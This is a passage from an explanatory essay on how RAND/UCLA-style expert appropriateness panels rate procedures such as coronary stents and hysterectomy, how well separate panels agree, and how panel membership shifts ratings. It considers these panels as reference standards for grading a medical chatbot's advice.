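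The rating also doesn't specify what should end the wait. Doctors who monitor low-risk prostate cancer instead of treating it often write this down in advance. The University of Toronto's programme, one of several compared in *Active Surveillance for Prostate Cancer*, counts any rise in the tumour's grade as a reason to start treatment. Advice that it is "reasonable to defer" is incomplete without such a trigger, even if a panel would support the deferral.

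Because panelists rate an average patient, the label also omits what the individual patient wants. Fitch and colleagues accept that a patient may choose differently because of religious values or how they perceive the risk. Scenarios can include some preferences, though. The list for enlarged prostates recorded whether the man found his symptoms acceptable. Adding such a yes-or-no variable to the Spanish coronary list would double its kinds of stable angina patient from 432 to 864.

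Assuming an average doctor and an average hospital causes a similar difficulty. A hospital with unusual experience or equipment may be right to depart from the panel's recommendation, and Fitch and colleagues ask only that its doctors explain why. A chatbot often has no information about where the patient would be treated, and is unlikely to have any about what he would pay. RAND's panelists ignore cost because the method leaves it to a later discussion among patients, payers and others, but a large bill may give a patient a good reason to wait.

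### Panels that rated waiting itself

Some panels have rated waiting directly. *Appropriateness Criteria for Active Surveillance of Prostate Cancer* (Cher, Dhir and colleagues, 2017) reports such ratings for the monitoring of prostate cancer. The cardiologists' criteria for severe aortic stenosis, a narrowing of the valve through which blood leaves the heart, are closer to the stent case. Bonow and colleagues describe 95 scenarios with up to six treatment options each, and in some scenarios one of the options was no intervention. The 17 panelists had to judge each option on its own merits rather than rank the options against each other.

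The American College of Cardiology's *2017 AUC for Management of Severe Aortic Stenosis* (2017) summarises the ratings. For patients with no symptoms, normal pumping function, a normal exercise test and no sign of rapid progression, not intervening was rated appropriate and replacing the valve was an option to consider. With a sign of rapid progression, replacement was appropriate and not intervening was an option to consider. Replacement was also appropriate with an abnormal exercise test. Comparing these scenarios shows which findings should end the wait, but the ratings don't specify how often to check for them.

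The panel was not entirely independent of existing guidelines. When some of its scores conflicted with the guidelines and other evidence, the group that had written the scenarios gave the panelists more data, and they rated again. This may well have corrected mistakes, but it also means that a model could agree with the final labels partly because it had learned the guidelines.

The best example of a panel judging how long patients can wait is *Placing patients in the queue for coronary revascularization* (1990). Naylor, Basinski and colleagues asked 16 cardiologists and heart surgeons to set the maximum acceptable delay for 438 invented patients. The scale, described in a companion paper, *Assessment of priority for coronary revascularisation procedures* (1990), ran from emergency surgery to a delay of up to six months. Panelists could also mark a case as doubtful or inappropriate for a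 procedure.

The 16 panelists rarely chose the same delay. At least 12 agreed on a single rating for only 1.4% of the scenarios (about six). When Naylor and colleagues reduced the scale to three categories (prompt procedure, waiting list or no procedure), at least 12 agreed on 59.4%. For stable angina, the most and least urgent ratings were more than three months apart on average.

That measure is harsh, because one unusual panelist out of 16 can produce a wide gap. The patient's condition generally affected the ratings more than which panelist was rating. Three factors accounted for most of the urgency: the severity and stability of the angina, the pattern of artery disease, and the results of tests for poor blood supply to the heart. The panel could therefore give a rough order of priority, but its exact time limits would be a poor reference standard.

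These panelists were also managing a queue, so they judged how long someone could wait for a procedure that the man with angina may never have. Time limits for queues have since become routine in Canada. *The effect of coronary revascularization treatment timing on mortality*, a study of stable heart disease in British Columbia, counts even the least urgent bypass as delayed after 42 days.

### A rating item for the man with angina

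A panel could rate the chatbot's advice directly if the item contained the whole plan. The wording below is an example, and the last column gives the closest thing an existing panel has tried.

| Part | Wording | Closest existing test |
|---|---|---|
| Patient | A 64-year-old man has stable angina a few times a month on the best medication he can tolerate. His stress test is clearly abnormal, his ejection fraction is 55%, his surgical risk is low, and a scan has ruled out serious left main disease. He says the pain does not stop him doing anything he cares about. | Coronary panels rated similar patients. The prostate enlargement panel included the patient's view of his symptoms. |
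| Alternative | Angiography within six weeks, with a stent or bypass if feasible. | Coronary panels rated the procedures, without the date. |
| Deferral and time limit | Continue medication and reconsider the procedure in six months. | The aortic stenosis panel rated no intervention. Naylor's panel rated delays. |
| Trigger | Reconsider sooner if the angina becomes more frequent, comes on with less exertion or starts to limit him. Treat pain at rest as an emergency. | The aortic stenosis panel rated patients with and without warning signs. |

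Each panelist would separately rate the procedure and the deferral plan from 1 to 9, then rate whether it would be improper not to offer the procedure now. They would also give the longest delay they would accept before a review. "Reasonable to defer" would count as correct if the deferral plan had a median rating of 7 or more without disagreement. If the procedure also met that standard, a model that recommended it would be correct too. If panelists gave high ratings to both the deferral plan and the necessity of offering the procedure now, the moderator would raise the contradiction at the meeting.

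Giving four answers per patient would take panelists much longer. For the 432 kinds of stable angina patient, each panelist would give 1,728 answers, which would take roughly nine to twelve hours per round at the usual speed.

None of the panels described here rated all these parts together. The trigger is the least tested, because the aortic stenosis panel rated patients whose doctors had already found warning signs. It did not judge whether a man at home would notice his angina getting worse and act in time, and heart specialists may not be the best people to judge that.

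## Whether a second panel would give the same answer

Suppose a panel rated the item for the man with angina and judged it reasonable to defer the stent. Its nine members came from a much larger pool of qualified cardiologists, surgeons and general physicians. If the organisers had recruited nine others, the label might have been different, and a chatbot would then have received a different mark for the same advice.

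### Three things that "reliable" can mean

Researchers use the word "reliability" for three different comparisons:

| Comparison | Usual name | What a high figure shows |
|---|---|---|
| The same panelists rate the same scenarios twice | Test-retest reliability | The panelists are consistent with themselves |
| Members of one panel against each other | Inter-rater reliability | These particular panelists think alike |
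| One panel's labels against those of a separately recruited panel | Interpanel reliability | The label does not depend much on who happened to be recruited |

An evaluator who wants a reference standard mostly needs interpanel reliability, meaning that different panels give similar ratings. Nine experts could agree with one another, and give the same ratings a month later, even if most of their colleagues reject their view.

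*Optimizing deprescribing of hospital-initiated opioids*, a Delphi study with 13 participants, reports an "average inter-rater reliability" of 0.84. Despite its name, this figure compares the group's answers in the first round with its answers in the second. It was a sensible reason to end the survey, since participants had mostly stopped changing their minds, but it doesn't show whether 13 other doctors would have agreed with them.

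*The appropriateness method has acceptable reliability and validity for assessing overuse* (Lawson, Gibbons and colleagues, 2012) reviewed 37 studies of the method in surgery. Test-retest kappas ranged from 0.64 to 0.81 for hip and knee replacement, bypass surgery and carotid endarterectomy (an operation to clear a narrowed artery in the neck), so the same people do not fully reproduce their own ratings. A second panel would have this inconsistency too, plus any differences of opinion between its members and the first panel's.

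### The 1998 replication

The most direct test of whether separate panels agree is an experiment by Shekelle, Kahan and colleagues (1998), reported in *The Reproducibility of a Method to Identify the Overuse and Underuse*. They drew three nine-member panels for coronary revascularisation (a stent or similar procedure, or bypass surgery) and three more for hysterectomy from lists of experts nominated by specialty societies. They chose at random within groups (stratified random sampling) so that the panels would have a similar make-up.

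Each of the coronary panels described in *Appropriateness criteria* (Shekelle, 2009) had three heart surgeons, three cardiologists who place stents, one cardiologist who does not, and two primary care doctors. The panels had separate moderators but read the same studies and rated the same scenarios.

The researchers then reduced each panel's final ratings to yes-or-no labels. To measure overuse, they asked whether the procedure was inappropriate. For the coronary procedures, they also measured underuse by asking whether the procedure was necessary.

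| Label | Agreement among the three panels | Three-way kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Coronary procedure inappropriate, or not | 95%, 94%, 96% | 0.52 |
| Coronary procedure necessary, or not | 93%, 92%, 92% | 0.83 |
| Hysterectomy inappropriate, or not | 88%, 70%, 74% | 0.51 |

The researchers also applied each panel's criteria to patients who had undergone the procedures. The share of cases classified as inappropriate varied by 100% between panels, meaning that one panel's criteria classified about twice as many cases as inappropriate as another's. The share classified as necessary varied by 20%. Broder and colleagues found that 70% of hysterectomies were recommended inappropriately, but they relied on a single panel's ratings, and another panel might have produced a noticeably different percentage.

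These results are fairly encouraging for the man with angina, because the panels reproduced the necessity label best, and deferral would be wrong if the stent were necessary. But a yes-or-no label hides some disagreements. If one panel rated a stent appropriate and another rated it uncertain, the comparison counted them as agreeing because both ratings meant "not inappropriate". Agreement on the full set of labels must have been the same or lower.

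The experiment also kept more constant than a real repetition would. A second team starting from scratch would write its own evidence review and list of scenarios, perhaps in another country. The 1998 figures mainly show the effect of changing the panelists, so labels from two independent projects would probably agree less than those in the experiment.

The review by Lawson and colleagues reports interpanel kappas from 0.52 to 0.83 for bypass surgery and hysterectomy. Both ends of that range match the 1998 coronary results, and Shekelle is an author of both papers, so the review adds little independent confirmation.

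### How 95% agreement can go with a kappa of 0.52

The coronary panels agreed on 95% of the overuse labels, yet their kappa was only moderate. Rearranging the formula for kappa gives the agreement that chance alone would have produced:

chance agreement = (agreement − kappa) / (1 − kappa) = (0.95 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.90

Two panels can agree on 90% of cases by luck only if they give nearly all of them the same label. Here, that means each panel called only about 5.5% of the cases inappropriate. In a list of 1,000 cases, the results for two panels would look roughly like this:

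| | Panel B: inappropriate | Panel B: not inappropriate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Panel A: inappropriate** | 30 | 25 | 55 |
| **Panel A: not inappropriate** | 25 | 920 | 945 |
| **Total** | 55 | 945 | 1,000 |

The panels agree on 950 cases, but 920 of those are procedures that neither panel called inappropriate. Of the 55 procedures that Panel A called inappropriate, Panel B agreed on 30, or 55%. If an evaluator marks a chatbot wrong for recommending one of these 55, the chance that a second panel would agree is only slightly better than even.

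The same arithmetic gives two possible answers for each of the other labels, because chance agreement is the same whether 36% or 64% of the cases have a label. The published summary figures don't show which percentage is correct.

| Label | Implied share of cases with the label | Chance that a second panel repeats it |
|---|---|---|
| Coronary procedure inappropriate | About 5.5% | 55% |
| Coronary procedure necessary | 34% or 66% | 89% or 94% |
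| Hysterectomy inappropriate | 36% or 64% | 69% or 82% |

These rough estimates assume that the agreement rates and kappas describe the same cases, but they show why the two overuse kappas, 0.52 and 0.51, should not be read as the same result. A new panel would change about one in 20 coronary labels and nearly one in four hysterectomy labels. But among "inappropriate" labels, a hysterectomy label is more likely to stay the same than a coronary one.

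Two panels can also report very different rates of overuse while disagreeing about very few operations. If Panel A calls 40 of 1,000 operations inappropriate, and Panel B calls the same 40 and another 40 inappropriate, the rate doubles, but the panels agree on 96% of the operations. A smaller percentage change in a more common label can affect more patients. If one panel considers 300 operations necessary and a second panel adds 60 more, the number rises by only 20%, but the label changes for 60 patients.

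Fitch and colleagues describe the reliability of the coronary overuse labels as good and that of the hysterectomy labels as "less than adequate". The kappas are almost identical, so this verdict makes sense only if they were looking at raw agreement. They suggest that panels are most repeatable when there is solid evidence to extrapolate from and the outcomes are fairly objective, though they acknowledge that two procedures are too few to establish this. If they are right, panels are less repeatable for the kind of decision people mainly use them for, where the evidence does not settle the matter.

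### Three panels on cataract surgery

*Reproducibility of measures of overuse of cataract surgery by three physician panels* (1999) made a less controlled comparison, in which three panels rated a much longer list of 2,894 scenarios. One panel consisted entirely of ophthalmologists. The other two were multispecialty, and one met while the other worked by mail. The researchers then matched the records of 1,020 real operations to the scenarios.

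| | Ophthalmologists | Multispecialty, met | Multispecialty, by mail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real operations: appropriate | 92% | 92% | 70% |
| Real operations: uncertain | 8% | 7% | 26% |
| Real operations: inappropriate | 0.1% | 1.9% | 3.5% |
| Scenarios: inappropriate | 0.4% | 6.6% | 7.3% |

Depending on the panel, about one, 19 or 36 of 1,020 operations counted as inappropriate. The panels differed in specialty and in whether their members met, so the gaps between these counts are not due only to chance in who was selected.

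The ophthalmologists and the multispecialty panel that met each rated 92% of the real operations appropriate. On the full list of 2,894 scenarios, however, the multispecialty panel called 16 times as many inappropriate as the ophthalmologists did. The real operations covered only 259 of those scenarios, and few were in scenarios that the panels rated differently. The study suggests that the two panels may have matched on the real operations because there was so little overuse in those patients.

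The same thing could happen with a test set for medical AI. Most cases drawn from ordinary practice will be uncontroversial, and almost any panel will label them similarly. If an evaluator instead picks difficult cases to separate good models from very good ones, more of the labels will depend on which experts did the rating.

Across all the scenarios, the three panels had a weighted kappa of 0.53. Weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses, so "appropriate" against "uncertain" counts as a smaller disagreement than "appropriate" against "inappropriate". It can therefore be higher even when fewer answers are identical. Lange, Kopkow and colleagues (2020), in *Comparison of different rating scales for the use in Delphi studies*, asked patients awaiting knee replacement to rate the same 19 treatment goals twice, using several scales. The two answers were identical 88.5% of the time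 on a three-point scale and 67.8% of the time on a nine-point scale, but weighted kappa was higher on the nine-point scale (0.78 against 0.63).

This is because Lange and colleagues weighted each disagreement by the square of its size. A one-point change counts for 1/64 of the largest possible disagreement on a nine-point scale, but a quarter on a three-point scale. A patient whose rating moved from 8 to 7 therefore hardly affected the result. For a reference standard, though, a one-point change matters a great deal if it crosses the line between 6 and 7.

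### Other repeated panels

Shekelle's editorial describes another pair of panels, which separately produced criteria for coronary angiography, an X-ray examination of the heart's arteries. The kappa between them was 0.58. Researchers applied both sets of criteria to 9,356 patients with recent chest pain and suspected angina. Under one panel's criteria, 57% of the patients who should have had the examination had not received it, compared with 71% under the other's. Underuse was common by either panel's criteria, but the panels would disagree about a fair number of individual patients.

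RAND researchers later ran four panels at once on a question about definitions. Khodyakov, Hempel and colleagues (*Conducting Online Expert panels*, 2011) randomly assigned 119 specialists in improving health services to panels of different sizes, each with a similar balance of researchers and practitioners. The panels rated 11 possible features of "continuous quality improvement", a term that people in the field use inconsistently. After an anonymous online discussion, all four panels gave the same verdict on only five of the 11 features, and the four-way kappa was 0.36.

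The two larger panels agreed with each other slightly better (kappa 0.38) than the two smaller ones did (0.24). You would expect this, because one unusual member has less influence in a bigger group, but 11 features are too few to be confident about the difference. Defining a vague management term is also a different task from judging whether a patient needs an operation. The result is mostly a reason not to assume that the 1998 coronary figures apply to every panel that borrows from the method.

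Another way to check a panel is to ask ordinary doctors. Ayanian, Landrum and Normand (1998) surveyed practising physicians about angiography after a heart attack and found agreement with an expert panel on most indications. Doctors in New York and those employed by health maintenance organisations, a type of American insurer that also provides care, gave lower ratings than the rest. So the panel reflected general opinion quite well, but some groups of doctors would have classified some indications differently.

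Most projects have only one panel, so their organisers can acknowledge that another might disagree but can't test it. *The Development of Geriatric Assessment and Intervention Guidelines*, a Canadian study of care for older people with cancer, states that a different panel might have reached a different result. Some researchers now plan a comparison from the start. *Quality Indicators for Transition from Pediatric to Adult Care for Youth* is a protocol for two online panels and includes a test of whether their results match.

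### Which labels are likely to change

Even without a second panel, an evaluator can find some of the fragile labels by looking for contradictions. It would be odd, for example, to label a procedure appropriate for a patient with a negative stress test but inappropriate for the same patient with a positive one. The organisers of the 1996 Spanish coronary panel found 90 possible contradictions of this sort among about 2,000 indications. Fitch and colleagues report that most were borderline cases, in which slightly different ratings from one or two panelists would have changed the label.

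The Spanish panel met again to discuss the 90 cases and unanimously changed some of the labels, nearly always toward "appropriate". A European panel on endoscopy and colonoscopy had about 20 possible contradictions in 600 indications. Fitch and colleagues also cite two studies that found few such inconsistencies. One of them, *Panellist Consistency in the Assessment of Medical Appropriateness* (McDonnell, Meijler and colleagues, 1996), examined a Dutch panel that rated 1,126 coronary indications over two rounds.

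A panel's ratings can contain few contradictions and still differ from a second panel's, because the first panel could be applying a mistaken principle consistently. But the Spanish experience suggests that an evaluator should be wary of any label that one or two votes could have changed.

The Dutch software for enlarged prostates used a statistical model, fitted to all of the panel's ratings, to estimate the probability that each treatment would be rated appropriate if the exercise were repeated. For the man of 70 or over with severe symptoms, it gave 96% for surgery and 98% for the alpha-blocker. The model can correct for a mistaken rating for one type of patient by using the ratings for similar patients. But it was fitted to only one panel's ratings, so it had no information about how another group of experts would differ. Fitch and colleagues therefore claim too much when they present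 these percentages as the likelihood that "subsequent panels" would agree.

### The panel as a diagnostic test

A panel's criteria sort patients into groups, much as a blood test does, so researchers can describe their accuracy in the same terms. For overuse, **sensitivity** is the share of truly inappropriate procedures that the criteria label inappropriate. **Specificity** is the share of all other procedures that the criteria correctly leave alone. In 2001 Shekelle's team used the replication data to estimate both for the coronary panels, and his editorial gives the results:

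| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Overuse | 68% | 99% |
| Underuse | 94% | 97% |

Nobody can look up which procedures were truly inappropriate, so the estimates depend on comparing the panels with one another. Latent class analysis is the standard technique for several imperfect tests without a reference standard, and it usually requires at least three tests. Three panels can produce eight patterns of yes-or-no verdicts on a case. The shares of cases with each pattern must add up to 100%, so only seven of the shares are independent. There are also seven unknowns (the true rate of overuse, and a sensitivity and specificity for each panel), so in principle a statistician can solve for all of them.

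The basic version of this calculation assumes that the panels make their mistakes independently. That is doubtful for panels that have read the same evidence review and whose members trained in the same medical tradition. Comparing the panels cannot reveal a mistaken belief they all share. A sensitivity of 68% is therefore best understood as an estimate of how often one panel would identify the cases that similar panels would generally consider inappropriate.

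The accuracy estimates also contain much the same information as the kappa. Suppose 5% of procedures are truly inappropriate, and two panels, each with a sensitivity of 68% and a specificity of 99%, judge them independently. They would agree on about 96% of cases, with a kappa of 0.51. The replication's actual results were very close to these figures, so the estimates should not count as further evidence of accuracy.

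### When inappropriate care is rare

A specificity of 99% sounds almost perfect, but its practical value depends on how common overuse is. The table applies the coronary estimates to 1,000 patients who have had a procedure:

| Truly inappropriate | Correctly labeled inappropriate | Wrongly labeled inappropriate | Share of "inappropriate" labels that are right | Measured rate of overuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
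| 200 (20%) | 136 | 8 | 94% | 14.4% |
| 50 (5%) | 34 | 9.5 | 78% | 4.4% |
| 10 (1%) | 6.8 | 9.9 | 41% | 1.7% |

In the bottom row, most of the procedures that the criteria label inappropriate are actually sound. The panel is as accurate as in the top row, but there are so many sound procedures that mislabeling even 1% of them produces more wrong "inappropriate" labels (9.9) than correct ones (6.8).

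The economist Charles Phelps made a similar criticism of appropriateness studies in 1993. He argued that a panel's criteria, like any imperfect test, will misclassify some patients, and that these errors affect the published rates of overuse. The estimates in the table suggest that the panel overstates overuse when fewer than about 3% of procedures are truly inappropriate and understates it when more are. At about 3%, false alarms and missed cases cancel out.

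The criteria are much more likely to exaggerate overuse if their specificity is lower. If specificity were 90% and 5% of procedures were truly inappropriate, the criteria would correctly label 34 procedures in 1,000 as inappropriate and wrongly label another 95. The measured rate of overuse would be 12.9%, more than double the true rate. The hysterectomy panels disagreed far more often than the coronary panels, so the coronary estimates should not be used to defend hysterectomy labels.

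In 1994 Hicks raised broader doubts in *Some observations on attempts to measure appropriateness of care*. He thought it unclear what the ratings meant, how biased they were and how far they could be generalised, partly because panelists never had to state the assumptions behind their numbers. He concluded that the criteria might help doctors make decisions but were not robust enough to use in controlling patients' care. The later replication gave a partial answer about the size of the errors, but it did not address the unstated assumptions, because a second panel also supplies only numbers.

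### The developers' reply

The developers do not dispute that panels misclassify patients. Shekelle replies in the editorial that cardiologists already rely on tests with similar faults. Thallium scans, which use a radioactive tracer to show the blood supply to the heart, have estimated kappas of 0.45 and 0.66, and the kappa for reading coronary angiograms is 0.53. The overuse criteria fall in the same range, and the underuse criteria score higher. He also compares accuracy, giving a sensitivity of 84% and a specificity of 87% for thallium scans.

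Comparing kappas is reasonable, but comparing accuracy makes the panels look better than it should. Researchers can check a thallium scan against an angiogram, which is a different kind of examination, but they could check the panels' labels only against other panels' labels.

Coulter and colleagues defend the method on more practical grounds, writing that the 1998 study found it much less variable than doctors making decisions independently. If so, replacing a panel with one respected cardiologist would make the reference standard less repeatable. An evaluator who needs human judgment to score a model is probably better off using a panel, as long as they don't treat every label as equally reliable.

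Hicks wanted a randomised trial of whether patients do better when the criteria influence their care. Shekelle objects that it would probably be unethical to randomise patients to go without a procedure that a panel has judged worth doing. This is a good objection to a trial that withholds procedures, but researchers could answer Hicks's question by giving the ratings to some doctors and not others, and leaving all of them free to decide.

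The method's developers caution against relying on a panel's ratings alone to decide an individual patient's care. Shekelle and colleagues concluded in 1998 that the criteria may be useful for comparing groups of patients but "should not by themselves be used to direct care for individual patients". Fitch and colleagues say that basing a decision about surgery solely on a panel's recommendation would be wrong and sometimes harmful. By 2009 Shekelle accepted the panel's category as the default, provided that a cardiologist could depart from it and record why.

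Scoring an AI system falls somewhere between the two uses. A model's average over hundreds of scenarios resembles a comparison between groups, and some of the labeling errors may cancel out. But using one panel's label to declare that a chatbot gave one patient bad advice is much closer to the use the developers warned against. An evaluator should at least read the chatbot's reasons first, as Shekelle would expect with a cardiologist.

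## How the choice of panel members changes the ratings

The three coronary panels in the 1998 replication had the same mix of specialties, so most of the differences between them were due to chance. Changing the mix shifts the ratings in a fairly predictable direction. Doctors who perform a procedure rate it highest, doctors in related specialties rate it lower, and primary care doctors rate it lowest. Fitch and colleagues report that mixed panels consistently show this order, citing a 1995 study by Kahan and colleagues and a 1999 study of their own.

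### The size of the gap

Three studies measured the difference. *Effect of Panel Composition on Physician Ratings of Appropriateness* (Herrin, Etchason and colleagues, 1997) compared the three vascular surgeons on an American panel with its other six members. The panel rated surgery for abdominal aortic aneurysm, a dangerous bulge in the body's main artery. *Effect of Specialty and Nationality on Panel Judgments* (Bernstein, Lazaro and colleagues, 2001) compared surgeons with cardiologists on a 13-member European panel that rated 842 coronary indications. *An experimental study of the influence of individual participant characteristics* (Carpenter, Hutchings and colleagues, 2007) reported an experiment in England in which 346 general practitioners (GPs) and mental health professionals, in 20 groups, rated psychological therapies and antidepressants for conditions such as chronic fatigue syndrome.

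| Treatment | Higher ratings from | Lower ratings from | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aneurysm surgery, appropriateness | Vascular surgeons (5.1) | Other panelists (4.5) | 0.6 |
| Aneurysm surgery, necessity | Vascular surgeons (6.8) | Other panelists (5.8) | 1.0 |
| Angioplasty for stable angina | Cardiologists | Heart surgeons | 1.2 |
| Bypass for stable angina | Heart surgeons | Cardiologists | 0.6 |
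| Cognitive behavioural therapy for chronic fatigue | Mental health professionals | GPs | 1.2 |
| Antidepressants for chronic fatigue | GPs | Mental health professionals | 0.3 |

Even modest gaps can change a label, because each label covers only three points on the nine-point scale. The necessity gap is compatible with the finding that the 1998 panels reproduced the necessity label best. Each of those three panels had the same number of surgeons and cardiologists, so a difference between specialties would have affected them all alike.

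Herrin and colleagues investigated why the aneurysm panel's ratings differed so much from guidelines issued by vascular surgeons' societies. The panel's surgeons agreed with those guidelines more than the other six members did, but the combined label did not show this difference. A model that had learned the surgeons' guidelines would lose points when graded against this panel because it had taken one side of a professional dispute.

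Panels drawn from a single specialty show the same tendency. *Impact of Varying Panel Membership on Ratings of Appropriateness in Consensus Panels* (Coulter, 1995) compared two nine-member panels on spinal manipulation for low back pain. The all-chiropractor panel rated more scenarios appropriate than the panel of chiropractors and medical doctors did. Fitch and colleagues cite a 1992 study by Leape and colleagues with a similar result. The all-ophthalmologist cataract panel also rated far fewer scenarios inappropriate than the mixed panels did.

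The gap between specialties also depends on the patient. For *Indications for coronary revascularisation* (1997), Rigter, Meijler and colleagues asked six Dutch heart surgeons and six cardiologists to rate treatments for 1,182 invented patients. The surgeons judged angioplasty inappropriate, compared with medication, in 59.1% of cases and the cardiologists in 48.8%. They differed much less over bypass surgery, which the surgeons rated inappropriate in 34.2% of cases and the cardiologists in 37.3%.

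The two groups gave similar ratings when comparing bypass with angioplasty for patients with left main disease or disease in all three arteries. For stable angina with disease in one artery, their ratings differed by 1.5 to 2 points. So if the man with angina has only one narrowed artery, a panel's advice about which procedure he should have would depend heavily on who was on the panel.

Carpenter and colleagues point out that many analyses in this research treat each rating as a separate observation, although one person may have supplied hundreds. Rigter and colleagues report very small p-values, but these come from 12 people, so they are better evidence about those 12 than about surgeons and cardiologists in general. Evidence for a broader pattern comes from repeated findings across studies. Hutchings and Raine (2006), in *A systematic review of factors affecting the judgments*, examined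 22 studies that compared participants within groups and 30 that compared whole groups. Specialty was the only participant characteristic they found to have a well-supported effect.

### Doctors in the same specialty

A panel's ratings depend on which individuals sit on it, even when its mix of specialties is sensible. *Concordance of physician ratings with the appropriate use criteria for coronary revascularization* (Chan, Brindis and colleagues, 2011) compared the ratings of 85 practising cardiologists from ten American institutions with those of the official panel on 68 indications. The cardiologists gave their ratings before the official criteria came out, so they could not simply repeat them. Weighted kappa between individual cardiologists and the panel ranged from 0.05, which is barely better than chance, to 0.76.

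The Dutch ratings suggest some doctors are generally keener on intervention than others. One cardiologist gave the highest average rating of the 12 for angioplasty and the third highest for bypass, while one surgeon gave the lowest for both. Rigter and colleagues found no effect of age, years of experience or place of training. Carpenter and colleagues found small effects of age and sex, but these varied with the condition and the instructions, so an organiser could not easily correct for them.

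Who sits on a panel also depends on who is willing to take part. Carpenter and colleagues started from random national samples of clinicians, but only 6.8% of those they invited to the groups that met completed the first round. The people who accepted may have been unusually interested in the subject.

### Replacing two panelists

An invented example shows how a change of members can alter a label when nobody changes their mind. Suppose a panel with the same mix as the 1998 coronary panels rates a stent for the man with angina:

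| Panelists | First panel | Second panel |
|---|---|---|
| Three cardiologists who place stents | 7, 8, 8 | 7, 8, 8 |
| One cardiologist who does not | 7 | 7 |
| Three heart surgeons | 4, 5, 5 | 4, 5, 5 |
| Two primary care doctors | 5, 6 | Replaced |
| Two more cardiologists who place stents | Not on the panel | 7, 8 |
| **Median** | **6** | **7** |
| **Label** | **Uncertain** | **Appropriate** |

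A chatbot that recommended the stent would be correct by the second panel's label, but the first panel's label would give no firm answer to grade it against. Under the classic rule, neither panel has disagreement among its members, because nobody rated the stent from 1 to 3.

Changing panel members affects most labels less than this. Given the European gap of 1.22 points between cardiologists and surgeons, replacing two surgeons with two cardiologists on a nine-member panel would raise the average rating of angioplasty for stable angina by only about 0.27 points (1.22 × 2/9). A shift of that size mainly matters when the rating is near a boundary between labels.

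An evaluator who has the individual ratings can identify labels that would stay the same if any two panelists were replaced. A label is safe in this way if at least seven of the nine panelists rate the procedure from 7 to 9 and nobody rates it from 1 to 3. After two replacements, at least five high ratings would remain, which keeps the median at 7 or above, and at most two ratings could be low, which is too few for disagreement.

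### Does the panel's country matter?

For *Diagnosis and Treatment of Coronary Disease* (1988), Brook, Kosecoff and colleagues had an American and a British panel rate the same scenarios for coronary angiography and bypass surgery. The British panel was generally stricter, although both panels were told to consider only benefit to the patient and ignore cost. British doctors were used to a system that performed far fewer heart operations. They may have learned to reserve surgery for the sickest patients, and an instruction to ignore cost would not necessarily undo that habit.

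Later studies do not show a consistent link between panel members' nationality and their ratings. The European panel had 13 members from the Netherlands, Spain, Sweden, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. Bernstein and colleagues found that the Spanish members rated angioplasty higher than average for three of four conditions, but not bypass surgery, and they saw no pattern for the other countries. With so few members from each country, one person's high ratings could look like a national tendency. Bernstein and colleagues called the work a pilot study and wanted confirmation before multinational panels replaced national ones. Hutchings and Raine also found no clear pattern by country across the studies they reviewed.

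Comparisons between countries are also hard to interpret because the panels often include different specialties. Fitch and colleagues report that an American coronary panel included two internists, while a Spanish one had none because internists in Spain do not take part in decisions about coronary procedures. A Dutch panel on enlarged prostates consisted entirely of urologists for a similar reason. If a Spanish panel rates more procedures as appropriate than an American one, the cause could be differences in medical practice or the absence of internists from the Spanish panel.

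### Why doctors favour their own procedures

Self-interest may lead surgeons to overrate surgery without meaning to, since they earn money and standing from it. Consistent with this, Hutchings and Raine found that people whose work would be judged by a set of performance criteria were more critical of those criteria than other raters were. In an American survey about angiography after a heart attack, doctors at hospitals that offered angioplasty and bypass surgery rated angiography as more appropriate for patients without complications than doctors elsewhere did.

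Income alone does not explain the pattern. The chiropractors in Coulter's study still rated more uses of spinal manipulation inappropriate than appropriate. The Dutch surgeons rated bypass for stable angina slightly lower than the cardiologists did, although the surgeons on the European panel rated it higher. One of the largest gaps in the table comes from England's National Health Service, where therapists do not usually earn a fee per course of treatment.

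Loyalty to a school of treatment may affect ratings as much as money does. Carpenter and colleagues recruited many of their mental health professionals through an association of behavioural and cognitive psychotherapists, so it is not surprising that this group favoured cognitive behavioural therapy and gave brief psychodynamic therapy, which comes from a rival tradition, lower ratings than GPs did.

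Specialists may also rate a procedure higher because they know more about it. A surgeon has seen how patients recover and may have a better idea of the complication rate than a GP who relies on published averages. If the gap in ratings came mainly from unequal knowledge of the research, an evidence review should narrow it. Carpenter and colleagues gave a review to some groups and not to others, and found no significant effect on the difference between the professions. However, reading a review does not give panelists hands-on experience, so differences in experience could still explain part of the gap.

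*Appropriateness of Care* raises a different doubt about the knowledge explanation. Eight physicians who had rated 45 indications for carotid endarterectomy also estimated the chances of outcomes such as stroke with and without the operation. The researchers used those estimates to calculate how appropriate surgery should be for each indication. The calculated order had a significant positive correlation with the physician's own ratings for only two of the eight. This test has limits, because people are often poor at estimating probabilities and the calculation needs assumptions about how bad each outcome is. Still, if doctors' ratings do not follow their own estimates of risk and benefit, surgeons' higher ratings may not come from better estimates.

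Doctors in different specialties also see different patients, so they may picture different people when they read the same scenario. A surgeon mostly meets people whom another doctor has already considered suitable for surgery, while a primary care doctor also sees those who manage well without it. The Dutch panel used its meeting mainly to make sure that everyone had the same kind of patient in mind, but the specialties' ratings still differed afterwards. Picturing different patients seems unlikely to be the main cause of the disagreement, though years of seeing different patients could affect what each specialty expects from treatment.

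The evidence suggests that neither fees nor unequal access to research fully explains why surgeons rate operations more favorably than primary care doctors do. It can't separate the effect of hands-on knowledge from that of professional loyalty, because the same doctors have both. People who already believe in an operation may also be more likely to train as surgeons. Ratings alone cannot show whether the surgeons are too optimistic or the primary care doctors too cautious.

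### Conflicts of interest and the moderator

Organizers who follow the RAND/UCLA manual's advice to avoid conflicts of interest can exclude someone who is paid by a stent manufacturer, but they can't exclude everyone with a stake in the procedure without losing the doctors who know it best. Each member of the Dutch panel, for example, had personally carried out at least 100 invasive heart procedures in 1991.

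Organisers can limit the number of such members instead, as the American cardiologists do. *A minimum data set*, a consensus study on measuring outcomes in a disorder that compresses the spinal cord in the neck, set its limits in advance. No more than half of the participants could be spinal surgeons, and at least half had to come from outside the steering committee. Everyone had to declare conflicts, and the committee had to approve each person.

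The nomination process can introduce its own bias. Fitch and colleagues favour nominations from medical societies partly because societies that take part are more likely to support the results. But this gives a society of surgeons some influence over who judges surgery. Their manual also describes fixing the meeting date first and accepting whichever of the equally qualified candidates are free, which is harder to influence.

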